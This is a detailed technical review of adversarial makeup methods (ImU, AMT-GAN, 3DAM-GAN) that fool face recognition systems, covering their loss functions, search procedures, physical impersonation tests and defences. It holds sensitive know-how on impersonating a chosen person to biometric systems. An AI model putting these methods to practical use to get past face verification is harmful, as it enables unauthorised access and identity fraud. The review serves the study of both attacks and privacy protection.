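Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) describe StyleGAN, a GAN that produces photorealistic faces, in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its first network turns 512 random numbers into another 512 numbers, $w$, which describe the face to be drawn. The space of all possible $w$ is the intermediate latent space $W$. A second network draws the face from $w$, starting at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly doubling it.

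At every layer, $w$ determines the "style" of the picture. The layer holds a set of feature maps, each of which records where some visual feature occurs. The network rescales each map $x_i$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i,y)=y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+y_{b,i}$$

The fraction removes the map's average and spread, and the style values $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$, computed from $w$, set new ones. Karras and colleagues found that styles at the coarsest layers control pose and face shape, those at the middle layers control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those at the finest layers mainly control colour and surface texture. Each layer also receives random noise, which determines the position of details such as single hairs.

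A single $w$ can't reproduce most real photographs accurately. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) solved this by giving each layer its own $w$, which makes 18 lists of 512 numbers for a generator that makes images 1,024 pixels wide. This larger space is called $W^+$. ImU's generator makes images 256 pixels wide and has 14 layers, so a face in its $W^+$ space takes 7,168 numbers if each list has the usual 512 numbers.

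The extra freedom also makes parts of $W^+$ badly behaved. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, note that a generator trained on faces can draw even a car from $W^+$, but that the images between the car and a face are usually just noise. Real faces can also end up in such regions. This matters for an attack that starts from the wearer's photograph and moves away from it, because every point along the way should still look like a face.

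### Finding the wearer in several poses

The first step, usually called inversion, is to find numbers from which StyleGAN will redraw each of the wearer's photographs. One way is to train an encoder that predicts the numbers directly. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) introduced the encoder e4e, which keeps its results close to the original space $W$ because faces there are easier to edit, though this makes the redrawn faces somewhat less accurate. When An and colleagues tried e4e on people in different poses, it set their tilted heads almost upright and changed their eyes, noses and mouths. The other way is to adjust the numbers until the generated picture matches the photograph. This reproduced the poses better but the eyes worse.

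Most face generators are trained on aligned pictures, in which every face has nearly the same position, so photographs of turned heads differ from their training data. The ImU researchers used a generator trained on 104,000 unaligned photographs of celebrities and found that the random noise at its 4-by-4 layer determines the pose of the head, which had not been reported before. Karras and colleagues had found that noise leaves pose unchanged, and An and colleagues saw the same in a generator trained on aligned faces. The ImU researchers' explanation is that the 4-by-4 layer sets the coarsest structure of the picture, and unaligned training pictures differ in pose even at that scale.

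They use this to separate the pose from the rest of the face. The program generates many pictures with different 4-by-4 noise and measures how far each head is turned, using the width of the left half of the face divided by the width of the right half. In the paper's example, the wearer's photograph has a ratio of 2.56 and the closest generated face has 1.92. The program rotates and scales the photograph to match that face, keeps the noise $n_i$ that produced it, and then searches for the remaining numbers:

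$$w_i=\arg\min_{w\in W^+}\ \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(w,n_i),\,x_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the wearer's $i$-th photograph after alignment, $G$ is the generator, and LPIPS measures the visible difference between two pictures by comparing their features in a trained network. No step matches how far the head tips up or down, so the search for $w$ has to compensate for any difference.

Leaving out this alignment didn't change the attack success rate, which was 93.75% either way. It did make the pictures look worse, raising a combined score for unnaturalness and noise from 49.17 to 59.10. The alignment therefore helps whoever has to copy the makeup from the picture more than it helps to fool the model. (The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the noise as a way to keep the wearer's latent vectors from being strongly correlated. An and colleagues use it for the opposite purpose, to give the vectors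 for one person something in common.)

### One direction for all the photographs

The attacker could optimise the makeup for each photograph separately. The researchers tried this on eight pictures of one person, and the attacked model's confidence in the target was at least 0.9998 for every picture. But the style changed from picture to picture, and a person can wear only one makeup design at a time.

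ImU instead adds the same change $d$ to all the wearer's photographs:

$$\min_d\ \sum_i L\big(F(G(w_i+d,\,n_i)),\,t\big)$$

$F$ is the face recognition model, $t$ is the target person and $L$ is the impersonation loss. The idea builds on work such as *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), which edited facial attributes by changing a face's latent vector. If adding a certain direction to that vector darkens the eyebrows, it should do so in both frontal and side views, although different pixels change in each.

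The shared direction weakened the attack. On the same eight pictures, the model's confidence in the target now ranged from 0.49 to almost 1, with three pictures below 0.6.

The formula doesn't limit $d$ to changes that cosmetics can make. It can change the shape of the face as well as its colours, whereas Adv-Makeup could alter only the skin around the eyes. Someone copying the picture has to imitate a change of shape with light and dark tones. That may work from the front, but contouring can't change the outline of a nose in profile. The digital pictures may therefore be least realistic as makeup designs in the poses that ImU adds.

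### How far the face may move

With no limit on $d$, the model identified the pictures as the target with almost complete confidence, but they no longer looked like natural human faces. The standard remedy is to penalise the distance between the old and new latent vectors. An and colleagues found that this still produced odd results, including a green face, because the components of the latent vectors vary on very different scales.

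They illustrate this with a two-dimensional space in which the first number has a standard deviation of 100 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A move from (0, 0) to (100, 0) covers 100 times the distance of a move from (0, 0) to (0, 1). (The paper misprints this ratio as 10.) Each move is one standard deviation, so the two resulting faces should be about equally unusual. A distance limit of 10 would let the first number move by only a tenth of its standard deviation, but the second by ten standard deviations, far outside what the generator normally produces.

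The solution is to measure each number against its own spread. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) applies the same principle when inverting photographs. The raw latent numbers don't follow a bell curve, but Wulff and Torralba showed that they nearly do once one undoes the last operation of StyleGAN's first network. That operation, $\phi$, leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, so undoing it means multiplying negative numbers by 5. An and colleagues drew 100,000 random faces, computed the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every number on the corrected scale, and limited each component of the direction to a multiple $c_i$ of it:

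$$d_i\leftarrow\phi\Big(\max\big(\min(\phi^{-1}(d_i),\,c_i\sigma_i),\,-c_i\sigma_i\big)\Big)$$

If $c_i\sigma_i$ is 1, a proposed change of 1.4 shrinks to 1. A proposed change of −0.4 becomes −2 on the corrected scale, shrinks to −1, and converts back to −0.2.

This bound is only approximate. The formula applies the correction to the change $d_i$, but the correction is strictly valid only for a position in the latent space. If the wearer's own number is −1, adding the permitted 1 brings it to 0, but on the corrected scale that is a move from −5 to 0, five times the intended limit. The formula also treats each number separately and ignores the correlations that Wulff and Torralba's model includes, so thousands of changes that are each ordinary can together produce a very unusual face.

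The bound made the pictures look more natural. Replacing it with the ordinary distance penalty raised the attack success rate from 93.75% to 100%, but also raised the unnaturalness score by 7 points. As with the weights in Adv-Makeup, a more natural appearance comes with a somewhat lower success rate.

### Searching with gradients or by breeding

In a white-box attack, the program starts with $d=0$, generates an image of the wearer in every pose and computes the loss. It then backpropagates through the recognition model and the generator to find how each component of $d$ should change, takes a small step, applies the bound and repeats. Finally, it keeps the best direction found.

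For a black-box attack on a classifier, the researchers use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's confidence in the target. It starts with random directions and scores each by the average confidence over all the wearer's pictures. The best direction passes unchanged into the next generation. For each of the others, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring those with high scores, takes each component from one parent or the other, changes a few at random and applies the bound. The search stops once the average confidence is high enough, or after 100 rounds. The researchers report that the attack takes fewer than 100,000 queries for 1,000 samples.

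The attacker doesn't need a photograph of the target for this, but does need a system that returns confidence scores and answers very many requests. An online service might allow that, but a camera at a locked door would not. For verification systems, ImU relies on transfer instead, computing the makeup on three surrogate models and testing it on a fourth, as in Adv-Makeup.

### Results on edited pictures

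The wearers in the digital tests were ten men and two women from a collection with 20 poses of each person. An and colleagues attacked six classifiers, which covered between 2,600 and 10,600 people.

The methods had similar success rates in white-box attacks. On the classifier VGG16, ImU succeeded in 100% of attempts, printed glasses in 99.38%, and SemAdv, an earlier attack that edits facial attributes, in 99.71%. When the researchers cropped and rescaled the pictures and added noise to imitate a real camera, SemAdv's rate fell by about 20 percentage points and ImU's by about 2. This is a promising sign for makeup, although the test didn't include mistakes in applying it.

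In the black-box tests, the genetic algorithm succeeded more than 90% of the time on all but one of the six classifiers, but the pictures rarely fooled a second classifier trained on the same people. The researchers also report a black-box success rate 16 times that of existing methods. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the existing methods can't have succeeded much more than 6% of the time, so the ratio is high in large part because they did poorly.

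An, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe their verification test in *Official Code for ImU*. They chose ten target faces at random and attacked the copies of the four standard models that came with Adv-Makeup. ImU had a higher success rate than Adv-Makeup both with and without access to the attacked model. They published the comparison as a bar chart and don't state the false match rate behind their thresholds.

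Some of ImU's advantage must come from being able to change more of the face. A fair comparison would have restricted ImU to the eye region or let Adv-Makeup paint the whole face. In one example with FaceNet, both methods' pictures scored above 0.56 against the target, well over the 0.409 threshold from 2021, so both succeeded. The visible difference is the patch that Adv-Makeup leaves around the eyes.

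A hundred people recruited online each answered six questions about the edited pictures. When asked whether a made-up face belonged to the wearer or the target, all of them chose the wearer, so ImU had not simply drawn the target's face. In a second task, participants saw the wearer in one pose and picked which of two pictures in another pose showed the same makeup. About 95% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

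These answers support the claim of consistency, but neither task asked whether the faces looked strange, which is all a guard needs to notice. In a separate survey of 240 people, far more participants chose the printed glasses as more noticeable than chose ImU's makeup, but patterned glasses are a weak baseline. All three comparisons used computer-generated pictures, which may look smoother than the same design in real foundation and lipstick.

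### Targets the model already found similar

The high success rates on classifiers depend on a favourable choice of targets. For each wearer, An and colleagues targeted the 20 people whom the classifier already ranked highest. These are the top 0.8% of identities in the smallest classifier and the top 0.2% in the largest. They justify this choice by saying that natural makeup may not be enough to make a wearer pass for someone the model ranks very low.

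Their appendix tests that explanation by drawing targets from a wider pool. The average success rate over the six classifiers stayed at about 90% when targets came from the most similar fifth of all people, but fell to 44% when they came from the whole list. The printed glasses reached 51% in that last test, so ImU loses its lead when targets are arbitrary. The researchers attribute this to the stricter limits on what makeup can do.

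The 90% figure is relevant to an attacker who may be willing to imitate any of the thousands of people in a building to get inside, while the 44% applies to someone who must pass for one particular person. Other researchers have tested these situations separately. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), which projected computed patterns onto faces, used fixed celebrity targets in one test and the five people most similar to each attacker in another. In the pixel-noise study mentioned above, young white men succeeded in 25.65% of attempts against one another, compared with 10.4% for random pairs from the whole dataset.

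Skin colour also affected ImU's results. On a classifier trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of celebrity photographs, dark-skinned wearers succeeded in 98.44% of attempts against random dark-skinned targets but 53.98% against light-skinned ones. Light-skinned wearers succeeded in about 60% of attempts against either group. Only about 5% of the people in VGGFace2 have dark skin, and the researchers think this leads the model to score them as similar to one another, which would make it easier for them to impersonate each other. The test used only eight targets of each kind, so one or two easily confused people could have shifted the rates considerably.

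### Makeup by cosmetology students

For the physical tests, cosmetology students received the wearer's original pictures, the generated ones and images of the difference between the two. They applied the makeup, and the researchers photographed the result and computed new difference images. If these didn't match the earlier difference images, the students could adjust the makeup and try again.

This procedure is more careful than the one in the corridor study, where a makeup artist copied the design by eye. It reduces application errors but does not measure how much error the design would tolerate. An attacker could use the same procedure at home with a camera if the lighting there resembled the lighting at the attacked system.

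The first target was an actor, one of the 2,600 or so people the VGG16 classifier could identify. In all four published photographs of the makeup, the classifier identified the wearer as the actor, with confidence between 0.83 and 0.99. For comparison, An and colleagues collected new photographs of the actor himself. A cut-off of 0.5853 would have accepted 60% of these. Every photograph of the makeup passed it, so the wearer scored higher than the actor did in many of his own photographs. The same wearer also impersonated an actress, with confidence between 0.62 and 0.73. In the photographs, printed glasses failed to impersonate either target.

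A classifier with 2,600 people is a much harder test than one with eight colleagues, because the makeup has to make one person score higher than thousands of others. The pictures of the actor and actress are therefore stronger evidence than the confidence scores of 0.9 and above in the better-known test on Clarifai.

### Eight people on Clarifai

Clarifai lets customers train their own classifiers on its online platform. The researchers uploaded about 2,000 photographs of eight people chosen at random from VGGFace2, trained a classifier on them and attacked it with the genetic algorithm. The wearer was not one of the eight, and the target was not the person the classifier ranked first for the wearer. The table gives the classifier's confidence in the target for the four published pictures at each stage.

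| Stage | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Edited picture | 0.957 | 0.986 | 0.969 |
| Makeup applied by hand | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.950 |

The main changes were a pink and purple tint to the skin, shorter and more arched eyebrows, pink lipstick, and different contours and highlights. In an example with another target, the confidence was at most 0.23 for the bare face and above 0.90 for every edited picture and every photograph of the makeup.

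ImU shows the same design both digitally and on skin, whereas Adv-Makeup's physical test had no matching digital condition. Almost all of the effect seems to have survived on skin. The computer-generated stickers in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, however, achieved impersonation only about half as often when people wore them. But that figure comes from 3,300 physical tests, while the table above rests on four photographs of one design. Confidence scores near 1 also hide losses, since a large drop in the underlying score may barely lower them. Success can depend strongly on pose too, as wearers in the sticker study who looked straight at the camera could hardly fool an ArcFace model. A few published angles may therefore miss the difficult ones.

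The classifier is also a poor substitute for a commercial face recognition service, because it had to give the outsider one of eight names. The low scores for the bare face show that the makeup caused the change, but they don't show that the wearer would have matched the target's photograph in a verification test.

The physical evidence covers only Clarifai, although the introduction says that attackers can physically attack "the online commercial services". The other service is Face++, whose verification product compares two faces and would have been the more informative test. The appendix on Face++ plots success rates at different thresholds and shows ImU doing better than Adv-Makeup, but it does not mention makeup on a real face. Both companies gave permission for the tests, and one of the researchers worked for Clarifai.

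An and colleagues don't state how many people wore the makeup. The two VGG16 examples show the same wearer, and in the text about Clarifai they mention "attackers" without giving a number. They publish sixteen photographs of makeup for four targets, but they report no overall success rate for the physical tests, don't say whether any designs failed, and show no wearer in ordinary makeup for comparison. The results show that hand-applied makeup can achieve impersonation across several poses on these classifiers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

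### Models trained on altered faces

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures, labelled with the correct names, to a model's training data. The researchers tested four versions of it on two kinds of network, VGG16 and ResNet34, again using classifiers that recognise eight people.

Training on pixel noise didn't stop ImU, which is unsurprising because a change of makeup looks nothing like noise. Two other defences, GAT and AdvMix, create their training pictures with StyleGAN and resemble the attack more closely. GAT searches for misleading styles and noise, while AdvMix swaps in random fine styles and keeps the most misleading results. On VGG16, ImU still succeeded in 88% of attempts against GAT and 86% against AdvMix. On ResNet34, the rates were 74% and 90%. The attack also got through when the defender trained the model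 on pictures made by ImU itself.

An and colleagues attribute this failure to the attackers being outsiders, since no training set can cover everyone outside the system. The design of the classifier probably adds to the problem. Altered pictures of the eight members train the model to recognise those members in unusual styles, but not to reject strangers, which a classifier without a "none of these" answer couldn't do anyway. The defence's failure on eight-person classifiers is therefore poor evidence about systems that compare embeddings.

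More recent work on such systems is somewhat more encouraging. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned recognition models on faces altered in the latent space of StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator. They trained each model to keep an altered face close to another picture of the same person and away from the most similar stranger in the batch. They then tested how often, at a false match rate of 1%, the model still matched two pictures of one person after a white-box attack had altered one of them.

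The training raised a ResNet model's share of correct matches on the LFW photographs from 70.8% to 84.3% at a moderate attack strength, and from 39.5% to 50.7% at the highest. On a second set of photographs, the share at the highest strength rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%. The training also helped against a diffusion-based attack that it hadn't included. The models remained as accurate as before on unaltered pictures.

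These were dodging attacks on image files, and the alterations included age, pose and lighting, which makeup can't change. Shapira and colleagues chose dodging because they expected it to be harder to defend against than impersonation. They didn't test whether a model trained this way would also stop an outsider wearing makeup from matching a target, the case where An and colleagues' defence failed.

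## AMT-GAN and 3DAM-GAN: makeup copied from a reference photograph

From 2022, researchers also used adversarial makeup to protect the photographs that people post online, not only to fool cameras. A company can collect these photographs, compute an embedding for each and later search them for any face. Clearview, the example in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, gathered more than 3 billion images from social networks without the consent of the people in them.

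A person can stay out of such searches by running software that adds makeup to a photograph before posting it. The makeup exists only in the picture, so nobody has to apply it, and the software controls every pixel. But the person can't find out which recognition model a searcher will use, so the makeup has to work against unknown models. The face also has to remain recognisable to friends.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, tried to protect photographs with pixel noise, using a method called TIP-IM. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, considered the noise too noticeable, so they allowed larger changes but made them look like makeup. Their system, AMT-GAN (adversarial makeup transfer GAN), copies the makeup from a second photograph and hides the attack in it.

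### How AMT-GAN copies the makeup

The generator $G$ takes a bare-faced photograph $x$ and a reference photograph $y$ of someone else wearing makeup. The output $G(x,y)$ should show the face from $x$ with the makeup from $y$. Hu and colleagues took the network design from PSGAN, an ordinary makeup transfer system, and trained it on 1,115 bare faces and 2,719 faces with makeup. Only the attack loss uses $x_t$, a photograph of the target person, so each generator is trained for one target. It can still process any wearer and any reference in about 0.14 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for TIP-IM.

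No photograph shows the wearer in the reference makeup, so the program makes a rough substitute by histogram matching. It recolours the wearer's lips, eye shadow area and skin until each has the same mix of colours as in the reference. If a tenth of the reference's lip pixels are dark red, a tenth of the wearer's become dark red. With $HM(x,y)$ for the recoloured photograph, the makeup loss is

$$L_{\text{make}}=\|G(x,y)-HM(x,y)\|_2+\|G(y,x)-HM(y,x)\|_2.$$

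The second half covers the reverse direction, in which the made-up person takes on the bare look of $x$. This loss comes from BeautyGAN. *DiffAM* (2024), a paper on a later generator, notes that many methods have adopted the loss. Two discriminators check that the results look like real faces with and without makeup.

### Why the attack conflicts with cycle consistency

Lin and colleagues' Cycle-GAN had one generator to add makeup and another to remove it. AMT-GAN uses the same generator for both, so its cycle-consistency loss is

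$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\|G(G(x,y),x)-x\|_1$$

The attack interferes with this round trip. Hu and colleagues explain that the first pass produces an adversarial picture, and the generator may then fail to extract the right features from it. The generator has learned to extract features from clean photographs, not adversarial ones. The restored face can therefore differ considerably from the original.

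The losses also conflict in the second pass. The attack loss trains the generator to make faces resemble the target in both directions, including when it removes makeup. Suppose the first pass raises a face's similarity to the target from 0 to 0.4. The cycle loss requires the second pass to bring it back to 0, but the attack loss has trained the same network to raise it.

Hu and colleagues resolved the conflict with a second network, the regularisation module $H$. It receives a picture from the generator and returns one with the same face and makeup but without the attack. Its building blocks come from software that sharpens low-resolution images. The new loss applies $H$ after each pass. The first pass turns the bare face $x$ into $x'$, and the second turns $x'$ into $x''$:

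$$x'=H(G(x,y)),\qquad x''=H(G(x',x))$$

In the first pass, $G$ adds makeup and the attack, and $H$ strips out the attack. In the second, $G$ removes the makeup but adds the attack again, and $H$ strips it out once more. Only then does the program compare the result with $x$. It treats the made-up face $y$ the same way, with the roles of the two photographs exchanged, and adds the two differences:

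$$L_{\text{reg}}=\|x''-x\|_1+\|y''-y\|_1$$

The generator can now keep its attack without paying for it in the cycle loss.

### The full loss and joint training

The generator's attack loss averages the impersonation loss over $K$ surrogate models $F_k$:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{G}=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[2-\cos\big(F_k(x_t),F_k(T(G(x,y)))\big)-\cos\big(F_k(x_t),F_k(T(G(y,x)))\big)\Big]$$

With a set probability, $T$ resizes the picture or adds random noise before the surrogate scores it, which discourages changes that work only on one exact image. The module $H$ is trained to undo the attack. Its loss contains the term $1-\cos(F_k(x),F_k(H(G(x,y))))$, which falls as the surrogates recognise the wearer again.

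The totals for the two networks are

$$L_G=10L_{\text{gan}}^{G}+10L_{\text{reg}}+5L_{\text{adv}}^{G}+2L_{\text{make}}^{G}+5L_{\text{idt}}$$

$$L_H=10L_{\text{gan}}^{H}+5L_{\text{adv}}^{H}+2L_{\text{make}}^{H}+5L_{\text{idt}}.$$

The term $L_{\text{gan}}$ rewards each network for producing images that the discriminators classify as real, and $L_{\text{make}}^{H}$ keeps the makeup colours in the cleaned picture. For $L_{\text{idt}}$, the program uses one photograph as both source and reference, and the cleaned output should match that photograph.

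At each training step, the program picks a random source and reference, then updates the discriminators, $G$ and $H$ in that order, holding the others fixed each time. Hu and colleagues didn't train the discriminators on $H$'s pictures because they wanted to keep the adversarial training stable. After training, the user needs only $G$ to produce a protected photograph. A searcher might be able to undo the protection by training a module like $H$, but the experiments don't test this.

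### What AMT-GAN achieved

Hu and colleagues tested AMT-GAN on 1,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection and 332 faces without makeup from LADN. They divided the pictures into four groups, assigned each group one target person, and attacked each of the four standard models in turn, using the other three as surrogates. The table gives impersonation success rates in percent at a nominal FMR of 1%.

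| Attacked model | CelebA-HQ: unedited | CelebA-HQ: TIP-IM | CelebA-HQ: AMT-GAN | LADN: unedited | LADN: TIP-IM | LADN: AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.29 | 54.40 | 76.96 | 2.71 | 65.89 | 89.64 |
| IR152 | 3.80 | 37.23 | 35.13 | 3.61 | 43.57 | 49.12 |
| FaceNet | 1.08 | 40.74 | 16.62 | 0.60 | 63.50 | 32.13 |
| MobileFace | 12.68 | 48.72 | 50.71 | 5.11 | 46.48 | 72.43 |

Adv-Makeup reached at most 30% in these tests, so changing the whole face gave AMT-GAN a large advantage over changing only the eyes. Its advantage over TIP-IM, which adds pixel noise, is much less clear, since AMT-GAN averaged 53% and TIP-IM 50%, and TIP-IM worked about twice as often on FaceNet. The rates are also imprecise because the tests used only four targets.

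The results on commercial services are average confidence scores, although the paper's abstract describes them as a higher success rate. Face++ gave AMT-GAN's pictures an average score of 64.58 for matching the target, compared with 61.99 for TIP-IM. On Aliyun, a Chinese cloud service, AMT-GAN averaged 53.53 and the best rival, another pixel-noise method, averaged 32.37. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the two providers' recommended thresholds as 69.10 and 69.00. Both of AMT-GAN's averages are below these, so a typical picture would not have passed for the target. The scores also do not show whether the services still recognised the wearer, which matters more to someone protecting a photograph.

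Hu and colleagues measured image quality with FID, PSNR and SSIM. FID compares a whole set of generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. PSNR and SSIM compare each picture with its own original, and higher values mean a closer match. AMT-GAN scored 34.4 on FID, 19.5 decibels on PSNR and 0.787 on SSIM, while TIP-IM scored 38.7, 33.2 and 0.921. A PSNR of 19.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 27 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and 33.2 to about 6. AMT-GAN therefore changes a photograph far more than TIP-IM's noise does, but its pictures are slightly closer to real photographs by FID.

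Removing the regularisation module raised FID to 37.5 and barely affected the other two scores. PSGAN, which copies makeup without attacking anything, had an FID of 27.7. The attack added about 10 points to FID without the module and 7 with it, so the module removed roughly a third of the increase. The difference is plainer in the example pictures, where some faces made without the module have false shadows, distorted features or makeup in the wrong place. The comparison covers only appearance, not whether the module raised or lowered the attack's success rate.

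AMT-GAN worked and looked better on women. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of men in the training photographs. *PrivacyGAN* (2023), a paper on a competing method, says that photographs with added makeup don't suit everyone, and that AMT-GAN may produce no protected picture if the face is unclear.

### 3DAM-GAN: flattening the face

Lyu and colleagues criticised AMT-GAN for reusing an existing makeup transfer network without improving it. In their examples, AMT-GAN often copied the reference style inaccurately. A hand, a shadow or a turned head can also hide part of the makeup in a reference photograph. Their system, 3DAM-GAN, deals with this problem by copying makeup between flattened maps of the two faces.

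The program first fits an adjustable 3D head model to each photograph and reads off the colour at every point of the surface. It then unrolls the surface like the label on a tin. For a point $x$ to the side, $y$ up and $z$ forward, the position on the flat map, called UV space, is

$$v=\alpha_1\arctan\!\left(\frac{x}{z}\right)+\beta_1,\qquad u=\alpha_2\,y+\beta_2,$$

where the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values scale and centre the map. The bridge of the nose has $x=0$ and lies on the centre line. Points on the two cheeks with $x=z$ and $x=-z$ lie 45 degrees to either side of it. The same position on the map therefore means the same part of the face in every photograph, and flipping the map exchanges the left and right halves.

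The symmetry lets the program repair a damaged reference. A small network estimates a confidence $A$ between 0 and 1 for each position, helped by a map of which parts the camera could see. With $F$ for the reference's features and $F^{\text{flip}}$ for their mirror image, the repaired features are

$$\hat F=A\odot F+(1-A)\odot F^{\text{flip}}.$$

If a hand covers the left cheek and the confidence there is 0.1, the repaired left cheek is a mix of 10% of the left cheek as photographed and 90% of the right cheek. This assumes that makeup is symmetrical and that hands and shadows are not. When the reference head is turned by more than 5 degrees, the program also uses a mirrored repair for histogram matching.

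A second module copies the repaired makeup onto the wearer's map, and the program wraps the new colours around the wearer's own 3D shape. Unlike ImU, which could change the shape of a face, 3DAM-GAN is meant to change only its surface. The attack loss is again the impersonation loss averaged over three surrogates. It has a weight of 10, while the realism and main makeup losses each have a weight of 1. The total loss has no cycle-consistency term, so 3DAM-GAN avoids the conflict that AMT-GAN needed its extra module to resolve. Instead, a perceptual loss helps preserve the face by comparing the new surface with the original in a trained network.

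Lyu and colleagues compared the two systems using five random target persons. On CelebA-HQ, 3DAM-GAN's impersonation rate was 10 to 21 percentage points higher than AMT-GAN's at an FMR of 1%, and 7 to 19 points higher at 0.1%. On LADN at 1%, the gain was 5.5 points on IR152 and at most 2 on the other models, except on MobileFace, where AMT-GAN did slightly better. LADN was a poor test because 9% to 27% of the unedited faces already matched their targets. Adv-Makeup beat both systems on MobileFace with the CelebA-HQ portraits, at 70% against 57% for 3DAM-GAN.

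The makeup looked somewhat better too. FID fell from 28.2 for AMT-GAN to 26.8, and SSIM rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Without the symmetry repair FID was 31.5, and without the flattened makeup loss it was 35.6, so both parts seem to help. In tests on 1,000 pictures from each collection, Face++, Aliyun and a Baidu service also gave 3DAM-GAN's images the highest average confidence scores for matching the target.

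### Protecting a photograph by impersonating someone

For privacy, a photograph only needs to stop matching its owner, but Yang and colleagues trained for impersonation because a face that merely dodges could be mistaken for an uninvolved stranger. They proposed a list of targets who had given permission, or computer-generated faces. Lyu and colleagues give the same reason and add that a target makes training easier. The mathematics supports this, because a picture's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, where the slope is zero. The dodging loss therefore gives almost no direction for the first small changes, while a target provides one from the start.

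An approved target does not guarantee protection. Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, point out that resembling the target is of little use if the searcher's system doesn't contain that person. They also warn that a user could choose a real target in order to incriminate them. TIP-IM at least included both aims in its loss, which subtracts the distance to the wearer from the distance to the target:

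$$L_{\text{iden}}=\|f(x_{\text{adv}})-f(x_t)\|^2-\|f(x_{\text{adv}})-f(x)\|^2$$

AMT-GAN and 3DAM-GAN make the edited face more like the target's, but do not also try to make it less like the original person's. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with pixel noise showed that such a picture can match both people. Lyu and colleagues measured both impersonation and dodging with makeup. For dodging, they compared 10,000 pairs, each made up of an edited photograph and another photograph of the same person. The table gives success rates in percent on CelebA-HQ at an FMR of 1%.

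| Attacked model | Impersonation: AMT-GAN | Impersonation: 3DAM-GAN | Dodging: unedited | Dodging: AMT-GAN | Dodging: 3DAM-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 77.99 | 89.44 | 6.36 | 35.34 | 60.42 |
| IR152 | 36.27 | 57.04 | 6.40 | 38.25 | 67.30 |
| FaceNet | 47.10 | 64.33 | 6.74 | 43.99 | 82.11 |
| MobileFace | 47.22 | 57.24 | 11.87 | 43.20 | 58.67 |

IRSE50 matched 78% of AMT-GAN's pictures to the target. In a separate test on a different sample, only 35% of the pictures avoided a match with the person photographed. If both rates held for the same sample, at least 43% of the pictures would match both people.

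3DAM-GAN often had the opposite result. On FaceNet at an FMR of 0.1%, it succeeded at dodging in 98% of cases and at impersonation in 16%, so most of its pictures probably matched neither the wearer nor the target. Much of its protection may come from making the face less recognizable as the wearer rather than more like the target. Flattening and redrawing the face could have some of that effect even without an attack. Lyu and colleagues tested versions without the symmetry repair and without the flattened makeup loss, but settling this would require a version without the attack loss.

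In a search through all 13,233 LFW photographs, 3DAM-GAN kept the correct person from being the top match 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the face recognition model, and AMT-GAN did so 36% to 49% of the time. They kept the correct person out of the top five matches less often, 66% to 85% of the time for 3DAM-GAN and 22% to 33% for AMT-GAN.

Later tests confirm that AMT-GAN gives weak protection. Kwon and Zhang tested photographs of 100 people from each of two collections and found an average dodging rate of 32% in verification, compared with 12% for unedited photographs. In the second collection, the dodging rate against IR152 was 14% with the makeup and 13% without. Later diffusion-based generators did better in the same comparison.

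In the tests for *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, the Amazon and Face++ services still matched most AMT-GAN pictures to the people in them. The researchers attribute this to updates that removed the weaknesses the makeup had exploited. That may be true, but Hu and colleagues had measured resemblance to the target, not dodging, so the makeup may never have hidden people from these services.

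### Why a makeup artist couldn't use these pictures as instructions

Nobody wore the makeup in either study. A makeup artist might not be able to copy it from a protected photograph, because AMT-GAN and 3DAM-GAN can change the face in ways that don't correspond to any product. Guetta and colleagues did give their edited pictures to a makeup artist, but an operator had built those designs from ordinary products in an app.

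The regularisation module gives one reason to expect that an artist's copy would fail. Hu and colleagues trained the module to remove the attack while leaving the makeup visibly the same. To the extent that it succeeds, an artist who copied the visible makeup would miss whatever fools the models. It is uncertain how cleanly the module separates the attack from the visible makeup, because Hu and colleagues don't report how well recognition models identified the cleaned faces.

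Both teams also found that the choice of reference photograph had little effect on the success rate. Hu and colleagues tried ten makeup styles, and Lyu and colleagues tried references with different styles, poses and expressions. If the attack depended mainly on the lipstick and eye shadow, replacing them should change the success rate considerably. The generator may adapt each style to the target, but a simpler explanation is that it adds much the same subtle changes whatever the style.

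However, these changes are not necessarily pixel noise. In the tests for *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, mild JPEG compression weakened two pixel-noise methods but not AMT-GAN, and random noise affected AMT-GAN only slightly. Lyu and colleagues also printed protected pictures and photographed the prints. Using five pairs of photographs, they compared each print with another picture of the same person. The table gives the average cosine similarities.

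| Model | Threshold at 1% | Unedited | AMT-GAN | 3DAM-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

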